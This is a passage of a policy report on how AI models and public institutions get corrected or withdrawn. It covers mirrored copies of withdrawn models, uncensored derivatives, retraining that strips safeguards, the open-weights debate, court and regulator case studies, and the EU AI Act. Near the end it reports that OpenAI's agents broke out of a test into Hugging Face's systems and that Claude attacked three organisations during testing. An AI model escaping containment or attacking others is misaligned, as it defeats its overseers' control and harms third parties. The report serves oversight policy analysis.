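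The hosting company OctoAI had already put WizardLM-2 on its service when it ran the missing toxicity test itself and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another host, Novita AI, was offering the model in 2025, and a copy of the largest version was still on Hugging Face in 2026. Microsoft's approval procedure could have prevented the release, but the researchers skipped it, and after that it had no effect on the copies.

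In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was already public, contained links to child sexual abuse images. They also found that the model was the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. Runway, the company that had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face eight months later. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

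Just before the removal, two safety researchers asked Hugging Face and another hosting site, Civitai, why they carried the model, as they recount in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai kept its copy and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse.

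Within about ten days, a new copy was on Hugging Face, the site Runway had just left. Its description, which flishh reproduces, presents it as a mirror with no connection to Runway. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks the models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1% of the total.

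The original had received more than six million downloads in the month before its removal. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million recent downloads for the main mirror in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. These figures overstate the number of people involved, because automated software fetches old models repeatedly, but they are still strong evidence that the removal did not end the model's use. Runway could not have prevented the mirror, but Hugging Face could have blocked it. The model stayed easy to get partly because Hugging Face left the mirror online for more than a year.

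The removal broke software that relied on files in Runway's folder, unless the user had a saved copy. Nair, who posted instructions on Hugging Face, told users without one to point their software to a different copy. By contrast, a company that runs the model for its customers can end their access. DeepInfra had few customers using Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it replaced the model on its service with a newer one and redirected their requests.

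Two later Microsoft releases followed a similar course. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published a speech generator on 25 August 2025 and had removed its code by 5 September, after finding that people were using the generator in ways the company had not intended. Users had made a backup by 4 September. The description of one copy, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, dates the backup to the day before the removal, while another account, on GitHub (2025), dates it to just after. Microsoft still links to the weights of a smaller version, so it withdrew only part of the release.

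In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) released Mage-Flow, a family of image models. The official copy of one model has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but a user, M-vdBerg, had saved it around 30 July and uploaded it unchanged. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* relies on the original MIT licence, which permits redistribution, and offers to take the mirror down if a rights holder asks. Even if that mirror were removed, Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* would still offer repackaged and compressed versions.

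In all these cases, somebody cared enough to make a copy. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the 1.88 million on Hugging Face. A developer might well succeed in withdrawing one of those obscure models without anyone reporting it. Popular models are far harder to withdraw, and their faults affect the most people.

### How copies multiply

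Much of the copying is routine work by people who repackage models to run more efficiently. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. In a report on June and July 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted 1.79 million downloads for a compressed version of one model and 2.04 million for another. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models, found family trees many generations long.

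The most detailed count of copies covers models that people have altered to remove their safety training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 of these on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. One producer's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The other models averaged about 1.9, and some may have had none. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the uploads and no person checked its accuracy.

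After someone released a tool in late 2025 that automated the work, the number of new altered models published each month also rose, from about 89 to about 338. A developer that wanted to remove every altered version of its model would therefore face a growing number of them.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability. The same data suggest that removing the copies made by a few accounts might do more, because three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs believes that other people's copies of that account's models persist, but does not report how many.

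Correcting a fault is as difficult as withdrawing the model. A developer can publish a repaired version, but it usually does not know who holds the old one and cannot make them switch. In the earlier exposure example, a cloud host with 15% of the traffic kept a faulty version until day 180. Suppose instead that private operators with 15% of the traffic never replace the faulty version, while everyone else switches on day 1. Exposure after a year is (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 365), or about 56 full-traffic days. After five years it is about 275, and it keeps rising as long as those operators use the old version.

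### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A developer that cannot correct a model after release might try to build in safeguards that other people cannot remove, but this has so far proved difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones. People with the weights can retrain the model or delete code meant to block harmful uses. *TamperBench* (2026) adds that developers often test safety only on the original model, which can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Further training can weaken a safeguard even when the training has no harmful purpose.

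A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to retrain them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than earlier studies had tried. They were the most resistant in every comparison but one. Further training on harmless material did not bring the knowledge back either. However, attacks on the model's internal workings were surprisingly effective in one kind of test.

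Filtering works best for knowledge that a developer can identify before training and that few legitimate users need. It would not have stopped a lender's model from learning to reject applicants from one district, because nobody knew about that fault in advance. It also cannot help with a model that is already public. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the techniques for open-weight models as immature. A developer should therefore not yet count on them to make up for being unable to withdraw a model.

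### What others can still control

A hosting site can refuse to carry a model, and this probably limits the model's use more than one would expect given how easily it can be copied. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use or recommend altered models and found that 43% mentioned one registry, Ollama, from which a user can install a model with one command. The number of new applications grew more with the ease of installing models than with the number of models available. If Ollama stopped listing a model, many casual users would probably not look for it elsewhere, although a determined criminal would.

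But sites differ in what they will host. In 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders short notice, and users organised to save the files. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, more than 5,000 of the banned models then appeared on Hugging Face. Advance notice of a withdrawal helps the customers of a closed model, but when the model is open it also gives people time to copy the files.

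App stores, search engines and payment companies can make a harmful product harder to find or to profit from, but they cannot change the model inside it. The researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum recommended using all three against apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. These measures can work against a business that needs customers, but they have little effect on someone who runs a model at home.

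Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a particular model, and the largest models are difficult to run without them. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory to store its weights, far more than a home computer has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power because running them still takes computing power.

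Compression is weakening this control for smaller models. Hugging Face's report describes a model with 27 billion weights that keeps about 90% of its original ability when compressed to 1.125 bits per weight. It needs about 3.8 gigabytes instead of 54, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

The person or company that puts a model to use is often the best remaining target for the law. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer decides how to test and release a model, while the company that builds it into a product decides what data it can see and which of its actions need a person's approval. San Francisco's city attorney took a similar approach in August 2024 by suing websites that generated nude images of women and girls. Such liability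 could work well against an established lender, which has assets and a known address, but would do much less against an operator who is anonymous or has too little money to pay for the harm.

An order to shut down a model also cannot reach every copy once the weights are published. Seekr's *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026) points out that one proposed American law would reach operators in the United States but not weights already in circulation. Seekr has an interest in this argument, since it sells AI software and signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, but its description of the problem is accurate. Once someone has put a modified copy on private machines, the developer cannot shut it down, and the authorities may not know who can.

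### Delaying release and the shrinking gap

Delaying publication of the weights is the most reliable precaution, because the developer's control is strongest before they are published. A developer can first offer the model only through its own service, correct the faults that users find, and publish the weights later. Users will not find every fault in that time, but the developer can still fix the ones they do find for everyone.

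The effect of a delay also depends on what rivals have published. The November 2025 update found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If a closed developer withholds a dangerous ability, an open model may offer something similar within months. But Chinese developers may not keep publishing their models. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable systems.

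A government could also block a release, but a block in one country may only move the release to another. Buytaert would allow a block only if publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. These demanding conditions suit a government deciding whether to ban publication, but a developer should be more cautious about its own model, because it can postpone a release without proving that they are met, and it cannot reverse the release after publishing the weights.

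### The case for publishing weights

Kimi K3 set off a public dispute in the United States, where officials considered measures against Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces a letter that companies published on 24 July, urging the government not to restrict open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it among the opponents of open models two days before the letter appeared.

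The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that the benefits justify release. Hospitals, universities and small companies can use advanced models without building their own or paying the highest prices, and competition spreads the gains from AI beyond a few firms. Customers can adapt a model to their needs and do not depend on one supplier. More people can examine it for faults and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail too, and outsiders may be unable to tell when they do. If a few companies control all the advanced models, a failure at one affects everybody who relies on it.

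Publishing a model's weights also lets people other than the developer correct it. A hospital that finds a fault in an open-weight model can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer to agree that the fault exists. It can also keep a version that works well for as long as it has a computer to run it on. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who missed the model could have kept using it, and researchers could still test the 2025 versions that are now gone. Hugging Face (2026) points out that public institutions can also adapt open models under their own national laws.

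An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the signatories a practical example. The company asked commercial models to help analyse its records of the break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A filter that stops attackers can also stop defenders, but defenders who have their own copy of a model do not need the developer's permission to use it.

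Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, but disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. Because nobody can withdraw weights after release, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests first. He admits that this would work only if all countries, including China, took part.

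Anthropic would gain from stricter rules on its open competitors, and critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Many of the signatories also have money at stake, because they sell services built on open models. On the evidence, the signatories have the better argument for models whose worst faults are ordinary, because publishing the weights lets many people fix those faults and an old copy does limited harm. Amodei's argument is stronger where a single misused copy could kill large numbers of people, since careful use of thousands of other copies would not prevent those deaths.

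Neither side's argument offers much help to an applicant whom a lender's model wrongly refuses. Anyone who holds a copy of published weights can correct that copy, but not anyone else's. If the lender runs an open-weight model, an outside expert may be able to examine the original weights and demonstrate the fault, which would be impossible with a closed model. But the lender may have privately trained its copy further, and the applicant still needs someone who can make the lender correct it.

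## How courts, elections and regulators correct institutions

Voters, courts and regulators can all make an institution change against the wishes of the people who run it. They differ in who can start the process, what they can order and how they check the result. Their record also shows whether institutions are much harder to correct than AI models.

### Elections

An election takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has found a fault. Voters can only keep or replace an office holder; they cannot order the winner to fix a particular fault. If nothing improves, they usually have to wait several years to vote again. An election therefore corrects a fault only if voters know about it and blame the right person.

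Brazil provided an unusually good test of this. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each municipality, checking accounts, inspecting construction and hearing residents' complaints. In one town they found that a firm had charged R$5m for a road that should have cost about R$1m. The government sent its findings to prosecutors and the media, and posted a summary online.

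In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared 205 first-term mayors audited before the October 2004 election with 168 audited after it. The timing was random, so the two groups were similar, but only the first group's voters could read the findings before voting. Ferraz and Finan counted each mayor's violations, defined as cases of rigged purchasing, diverted funds or inflated bills.

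On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the difference could easily be chance. But that average combines good reports with bad ones. In the analysis that Ferraz and Finan prefer, the effect in percentage points was roughly

effect = 6.8 − (7.0 × number of violations)

One violation made almost no difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, which was roughly 40% among all eligible mayors. Two violations reduced it by about seven percentage points, and three by about 14. Voters responded more strongly where there was local radio. In a town with one station, two violations reduced a mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by 17.

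The size of these effects is uncertain. The preferred analysis leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even then the effect of each extra violation is significant only at the 10% level. When those municipalities are included, the estimated effect falls from 7.0 points to 3.8 and could be due to chance. Voters also had no way to punish the roughly 40% of Brazil's mayors who were in their second term and could not stand again.

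Achen and Bartels are much more doubtful that voters judge performance well. *Blind Retrospection* (2004) found that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In their best-known example, they believe President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach towns in 1916 because sharks had killed swimmers there that summer. This work grew into their book *Democracy for Realists* (Princeton University, *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy*, 2016). According to History News Network's *Review of “Democracy for Realists” by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels*, the book also argues that voters see the economy as better than it is when their own party holds the White House.

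Other researchers dispute the shark finding, and a similar result about college football games was probably a false positive. The broader doubt is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with the Brazilian results, because voters there had an independent report on one mayor's conduct, often publicised on the radio. Voters elsewhere seldom get such clear information. If a lender uses a model to refuse someone a loan, she cannot vote the lender out, and when she votes for a legislator she has to weigh other issues too.

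### Courts

Anyone with a legal claim can sue if they find a lawyer willing to take the case. A judge can then order specific changes, appoint an outsider to supervise them, and fine a defendant who disobeys. The litigation over California's prisons shows how extensive these powers can be and how long they can take to work.

California's prisons had room for just under 80,000 people but came to hold almost twice as many. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Plata* (2011), as many as 54 prisoners might share one toilet, and some waited up to a year for mental health care. Prisoners with serious mental illnesses sued the state in 1990. A court appointed a special master in 1995 to oversee improvements, and in 2007 he reported that overcrowding was making care worse. Prisoners with other serious medical conditions sued in 2001. California accepted a court order in that case in 2002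 but did not comply, so in 2005 the judge decided to put prison medical care under a receiver, an outside manager answerable to the court.

Federal law made it difficult for courts to limit prison populations. Schlanger (2013), in *Plata v. Brown and Realignment*, explains that since 1996 only a three-judge panel has been able to do so, and only after a milder order has failed. The panel must find clear and convincing evidence that crowding is the main cause of the violation and that nothing else would remedy it. Prosecutors, legislators and other officials can join the case, which makes a settlement harder to reach.

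In August 2009 a three-judge panel ordered California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of capacity within two years. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4 in May 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called it "perhaps the most radical injunction issued by a court in our Nation's history". In 2013 California asked the panel to cancel the order, but the judges refused and threatened to hold the state in contempt. In February 2014 they extended the deadline by two years, but demanded monthly reports and set interim limits (JURIST, *Federal judges grant California extension to reduce prison overcrowding*, 2014). If the state missed a limit, a compliance officer could release prisoners (Associated Press, 2014).

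California met the final limit in February 2015, a year ahead of the new deadline but almost 14 years after the second lawsuit began. It has kept reporting to the judges, with 89 reports filed by March 2024, according to the *Three‑Judge Court Quarterly Update* (2024) from CDCR, the state's prison department.

Reducing crowding did not by itself fix prison health care. The medical receiver had returned control of all but three prisons by October 2026, according to Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*, a summary by the prisoners' lawyers. Mental health care has improved much less. Prison Legal News' *CDCR Held in Contempt, Fined $112 Million in Longstanding Litigation* (2025) reports on a contempt finding and fine in the 1990 mental health case. That case also got a receiver in September 2025. That receiver planned about two dozen audits for 2026, according to the Office of the Receiver's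 *Receiver’s First Quarterly Report* (2026).

Correcting one institution can also move the problem to another. California met part of its target by keeping many newly convicted people in county jails, and Schlanger warned that jails in the state's 58 counties might then develop the same unconstitutional conditions. Prisoners' lawyers would find dozens of jails much harder to monitor than one state system.

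### Whether courts need political support

*The Hollow Hope* (Rosenberg, 2023) argues that courts achieve little social change without political support, because constitutional rights are limited, judges are not fully independent of the other branches, and courts have few means of carrying out their decisions. Courts succeed mainly when other people reward compliance or punish defiance, when businesses can carry out the ruling, or when officials who already want to act can use it as cover. Rosenberg's examples include *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion across the United States. Legal abortions had been rising for two or three years before the decision and rose modestly afterwards.

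Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?*, reviews objections to the view that court rulings have little effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a ruling, and one that speeds up an existing trend may still matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have waited. A ruling can also change who benefits without changing the total much, for example by helping poor women in states where abortion was hard to get. Dixon adds that courts can make their rulings more likely to work by setting firm deadlines and monitoring progress.

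The California case partly supports Rosenberg. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had declared an emergency over prison crowding in 2006, and the court let state officials choose how to reduce it. In 2016 voters approved Proposition 57, which widened access to parole and which the prison department calls its "durable remedy". But the state also fought the population limit up to the Supreme Court, then tried to have it cancelled. The court relied on politicians and voters to carry out the change, but California probably wouldn't have reduced crowding so far, or so soon, without the court's order.

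### Regulators

A regulator can usually start an investigation itself, and outsiders can request one. It can also employ specialists to study a product, which voters and most courts cannot do. Powers vary between regulators, and three American cases show how much this affects how quickly a problem is corrected.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to revise their instructions to pilots, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

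A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA could do this immediately and without a hearing. It approved new software and pilot training before allowing flights to resume on 18 November 2020, 20 months later. Airlines then had to modify each aircraft before using it.

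The drug Makena took much longer to withdraw. In February 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it to reduce the risk of premature birth. The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a larger trial. The results of Makena's larger trial came out in March 2019. About 11.0% of the women given Makena had delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo, so the drug had no detectable benefit.

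The FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal that October, and its drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer had a right to a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to one against the drug. In March 2023 the manufacturer, by then Covis, offered to withdraw Makena gradually. The FDA rejected the offer and ended the approval on 6 April, four years after the trial's results. Some of the delay was justified, because the first vote was close and women at risk had no other approved treatment. But the hearing process also allowed the manufacturer to keep selling a drug that had failed its trial.

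### Tesla's recall by software update

The third case is closest to correcting an AI model. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*.

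NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began on 16 October 2023 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars 57 days later, on 12 December. It disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add more warnings (Electrek, 2024). Tesla filed the recall itself, although ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* describes it as ordered by NHTSA. Tesla's choice was not entirely free, because NHTSA has the legal power to order a recall if a manufacturer refuses. NHTSA thus got Tesla to correct the cars with an update that only Tesla could send, and because it was sent over the internet, owners did not need to visit a garage.

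On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and opened another into whether the fix had worked. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily turn that part off. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered and could not identify any difference between when the warnings began before the update and when they began after it.

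Tesla has to report its progress every quarter. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is strong evidence that Tesla delivered the update, but not that drivers now pay more attention. Later crashes do not prove that the update failed, since even a good fix would not prevent every crash. To tell whether it worked, a regulator would need to compare crash rates or drivers' behaviour before and after the update.

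Members of the public can petition NHTSA to investigate a vehicle, but they have no say in whether it grants the petition. In September 2026 someone sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). In December it closed a separate petition to recall 2.2 million Teslas over unexpected acceleration, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). That decision may well have been right, since a petition can be mistaken. NHTSA's own investigations can also end without a recall. One into unexpected braking in Teslas lasted about four years and found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*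 (2026).

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to put the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A few companies may each have billions at stake in a rule that each member of the public has little reason to follow closely. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and their staff may hope to work for those companies later.

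The FAA's oversight of Boeing had some of these features. The law let the FAA authorise Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. In 2020, a US House committee found that some of these employees had not passed on important safety information to the FAA, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing's account of its own product, but it does not prove capture, because the FAA also lacked the staff to examine every part of an aircraft. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, two years after the first 737 MAX crash.

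Delay alone is weak evidence of regulatory capture. The FDA's staff wanted to withdraw Makena, but the law required them to offer the company a hearing first. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator repeatedly overruled its own specialists in a company's favour, or treated companies with more political influence more leniently. Ferraz and Finan looked for similar favouritism in Brazil and found no sign that mayors with more political power or larger campaign contributions had received preferential audits.

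### How different institutions are from AI models

The table separates the time each public body took to decide from the time the correction then took.

| Correction | Start of the count | Time to the decision | Time to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounded | First crash | 4.5 months | Less than a day |
| Makena's approval ended | Failed trial | 4 years | Less than a day |
| Autopilot updated | Start of investigation | 2 years 4 months | Updates began that month |
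| Prison crowding reduced | Second lawsuit | 8 years 4 months | 5 years 6 months |

In all four cases, deciding on the correction took longer than carrying it out. Only the prison case needed years of work after the decision, because California had to change sentencing, parole and the use of its jails. In the other three, someone only had to stop the use of a product or send new software, as an AI developer does when it withdraws or updates a model. All four cases ended in a correction, so they do not cover faults that nobody ever acted on.

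The contrast between slow institutions and easily corrected AI therefore comes partly from comparing a company's quick correction of its own product, such as OpenAI's rollback, with the slower work of public bodies. Companies in other industries correct their own products too. Boeing, for example, started work on new flight software after the first crash, before any regulator had grounded the aircraft.

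An AI developer is an institution, so voters, courts and regulators can usually correct a model only through the company that controls it. Voters can elect legislators who pass a law, a court can order the developer to comply with it, and a regulator can demand a correction if the law gives it that power. The developer's staff still have to make the change, and someone then has to check it. NHTSA could check Tesla's change by putting a car on a test track and covering the camera, but a regulator checking whether a lender had removed a faulty rule from its model would first need access to the model and the lending records.

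## Laws that let regulators order a model corrected or withdrawn

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a regulator access to models and the power to have one taken off the market. The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and another for AI systems with a particular use, such as scoring loan applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

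### From a request for documents to a recall

Three articles give the Commission increasingly strong powers over general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it can demand the documents a developer must keep about a model, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is obeying the law. The Commission must state the purpose of its demand, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

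The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly when the documents are not enough, or when it is investigating a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows access to include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. An evaluator with these powers could have repeated the experiments xAI ran after Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025, which outsiders could not do.

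Corrections come under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Elsewhere, the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing it from reaching more users, and recalling it as having it returned, taken out of service or disabled where people already have it. Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation before a recall, which lets the Commission move quickly but also gives a developer plenty to dispute in court. The developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

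Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request to correct or withdraw a model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15m, whichever is higher. If withdrawing a model would cost a developer a tenth of its revenue, a 3% fine would equal the revenue lost in about 110 days of withdrawal. A developer that expected the withdrawal to last much longer, and considered only money, might prefer to pay the fine. But it would risk further action by the Commission and losing the goodwill of its European customers, so a large company seems unlikely to defy a request openly.

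Fining a developer takes time. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. The procedural regulation lets the Commission act much faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on prima facie evidence of a breach and before it opens proceedings. But Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act does not contain.

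### How far the AI Office has gone

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve. The mildest of these is the request for information, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that some requests concerned safety and others copyright.

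That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

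As of 6 December, the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. There is no public evidence that the Commission has restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

The delay may have a legal cause as well as a political one. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Four months is also not long for a regulator, since the investigation of Tesla's Autopilot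 took more than two years to produce a recall. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament has nonetheless urged EU leaders to back the full sequence, from evaluations to removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Anyone can report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises, using a complaint tool the Office opened in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before dropping the case. The procedural regulation doesn't give this right to a person harmed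 by the model.

### The lender's model and the delay to December 2027

The Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a "high-risk" use, so its other set of rules covers the refused loan applicant. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Article 79 covers providers that don't. A national authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline the authority sets, which *Article 79* caps at 15 working days. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system if the company fails to act. Other EU countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object, and if nobody does, the measure counts as justified across the EU.

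In the earlier invented example, reluctant managers took 600 days to decide to revert the model and two days to do it. An order under Article 79 would replace most of those 600 days with the authority's investigation plus three weeks. This is close to what the applicant needs, but somebody would still have to notice the pattern.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, according to the National Law Review. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender with a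 faulty model has some reason not to redesign it. Until the rules apply, people can use EU data protection law to contest decisions made entirely by automated means. This might win an applicant a new decision, but it would not change the model.

Article 79 still has uses during the postponement. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, the procedure also applies to prohibited systems and to systems that present a risk while breaching the Act's transparency rules. Since August 2026, those rules have required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

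### China's duty to retrain

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as "model optimisation training", and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to prevent such content from appearing again, but the final text drops that deadline and requires only prompt action.

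The wording gives retraining as one example of a remedy, so a provider could perhaps satisfy an official with a good filter. That flexibility is sensible because retraining can be imprecise. Other articles help enforce the duty by letting authorities inspect a service, require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. Providers must also run a complaints procedure and publish how long it takes. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force from September 2025, and a general provision on AI in its Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026, but neither replaces Article 14.

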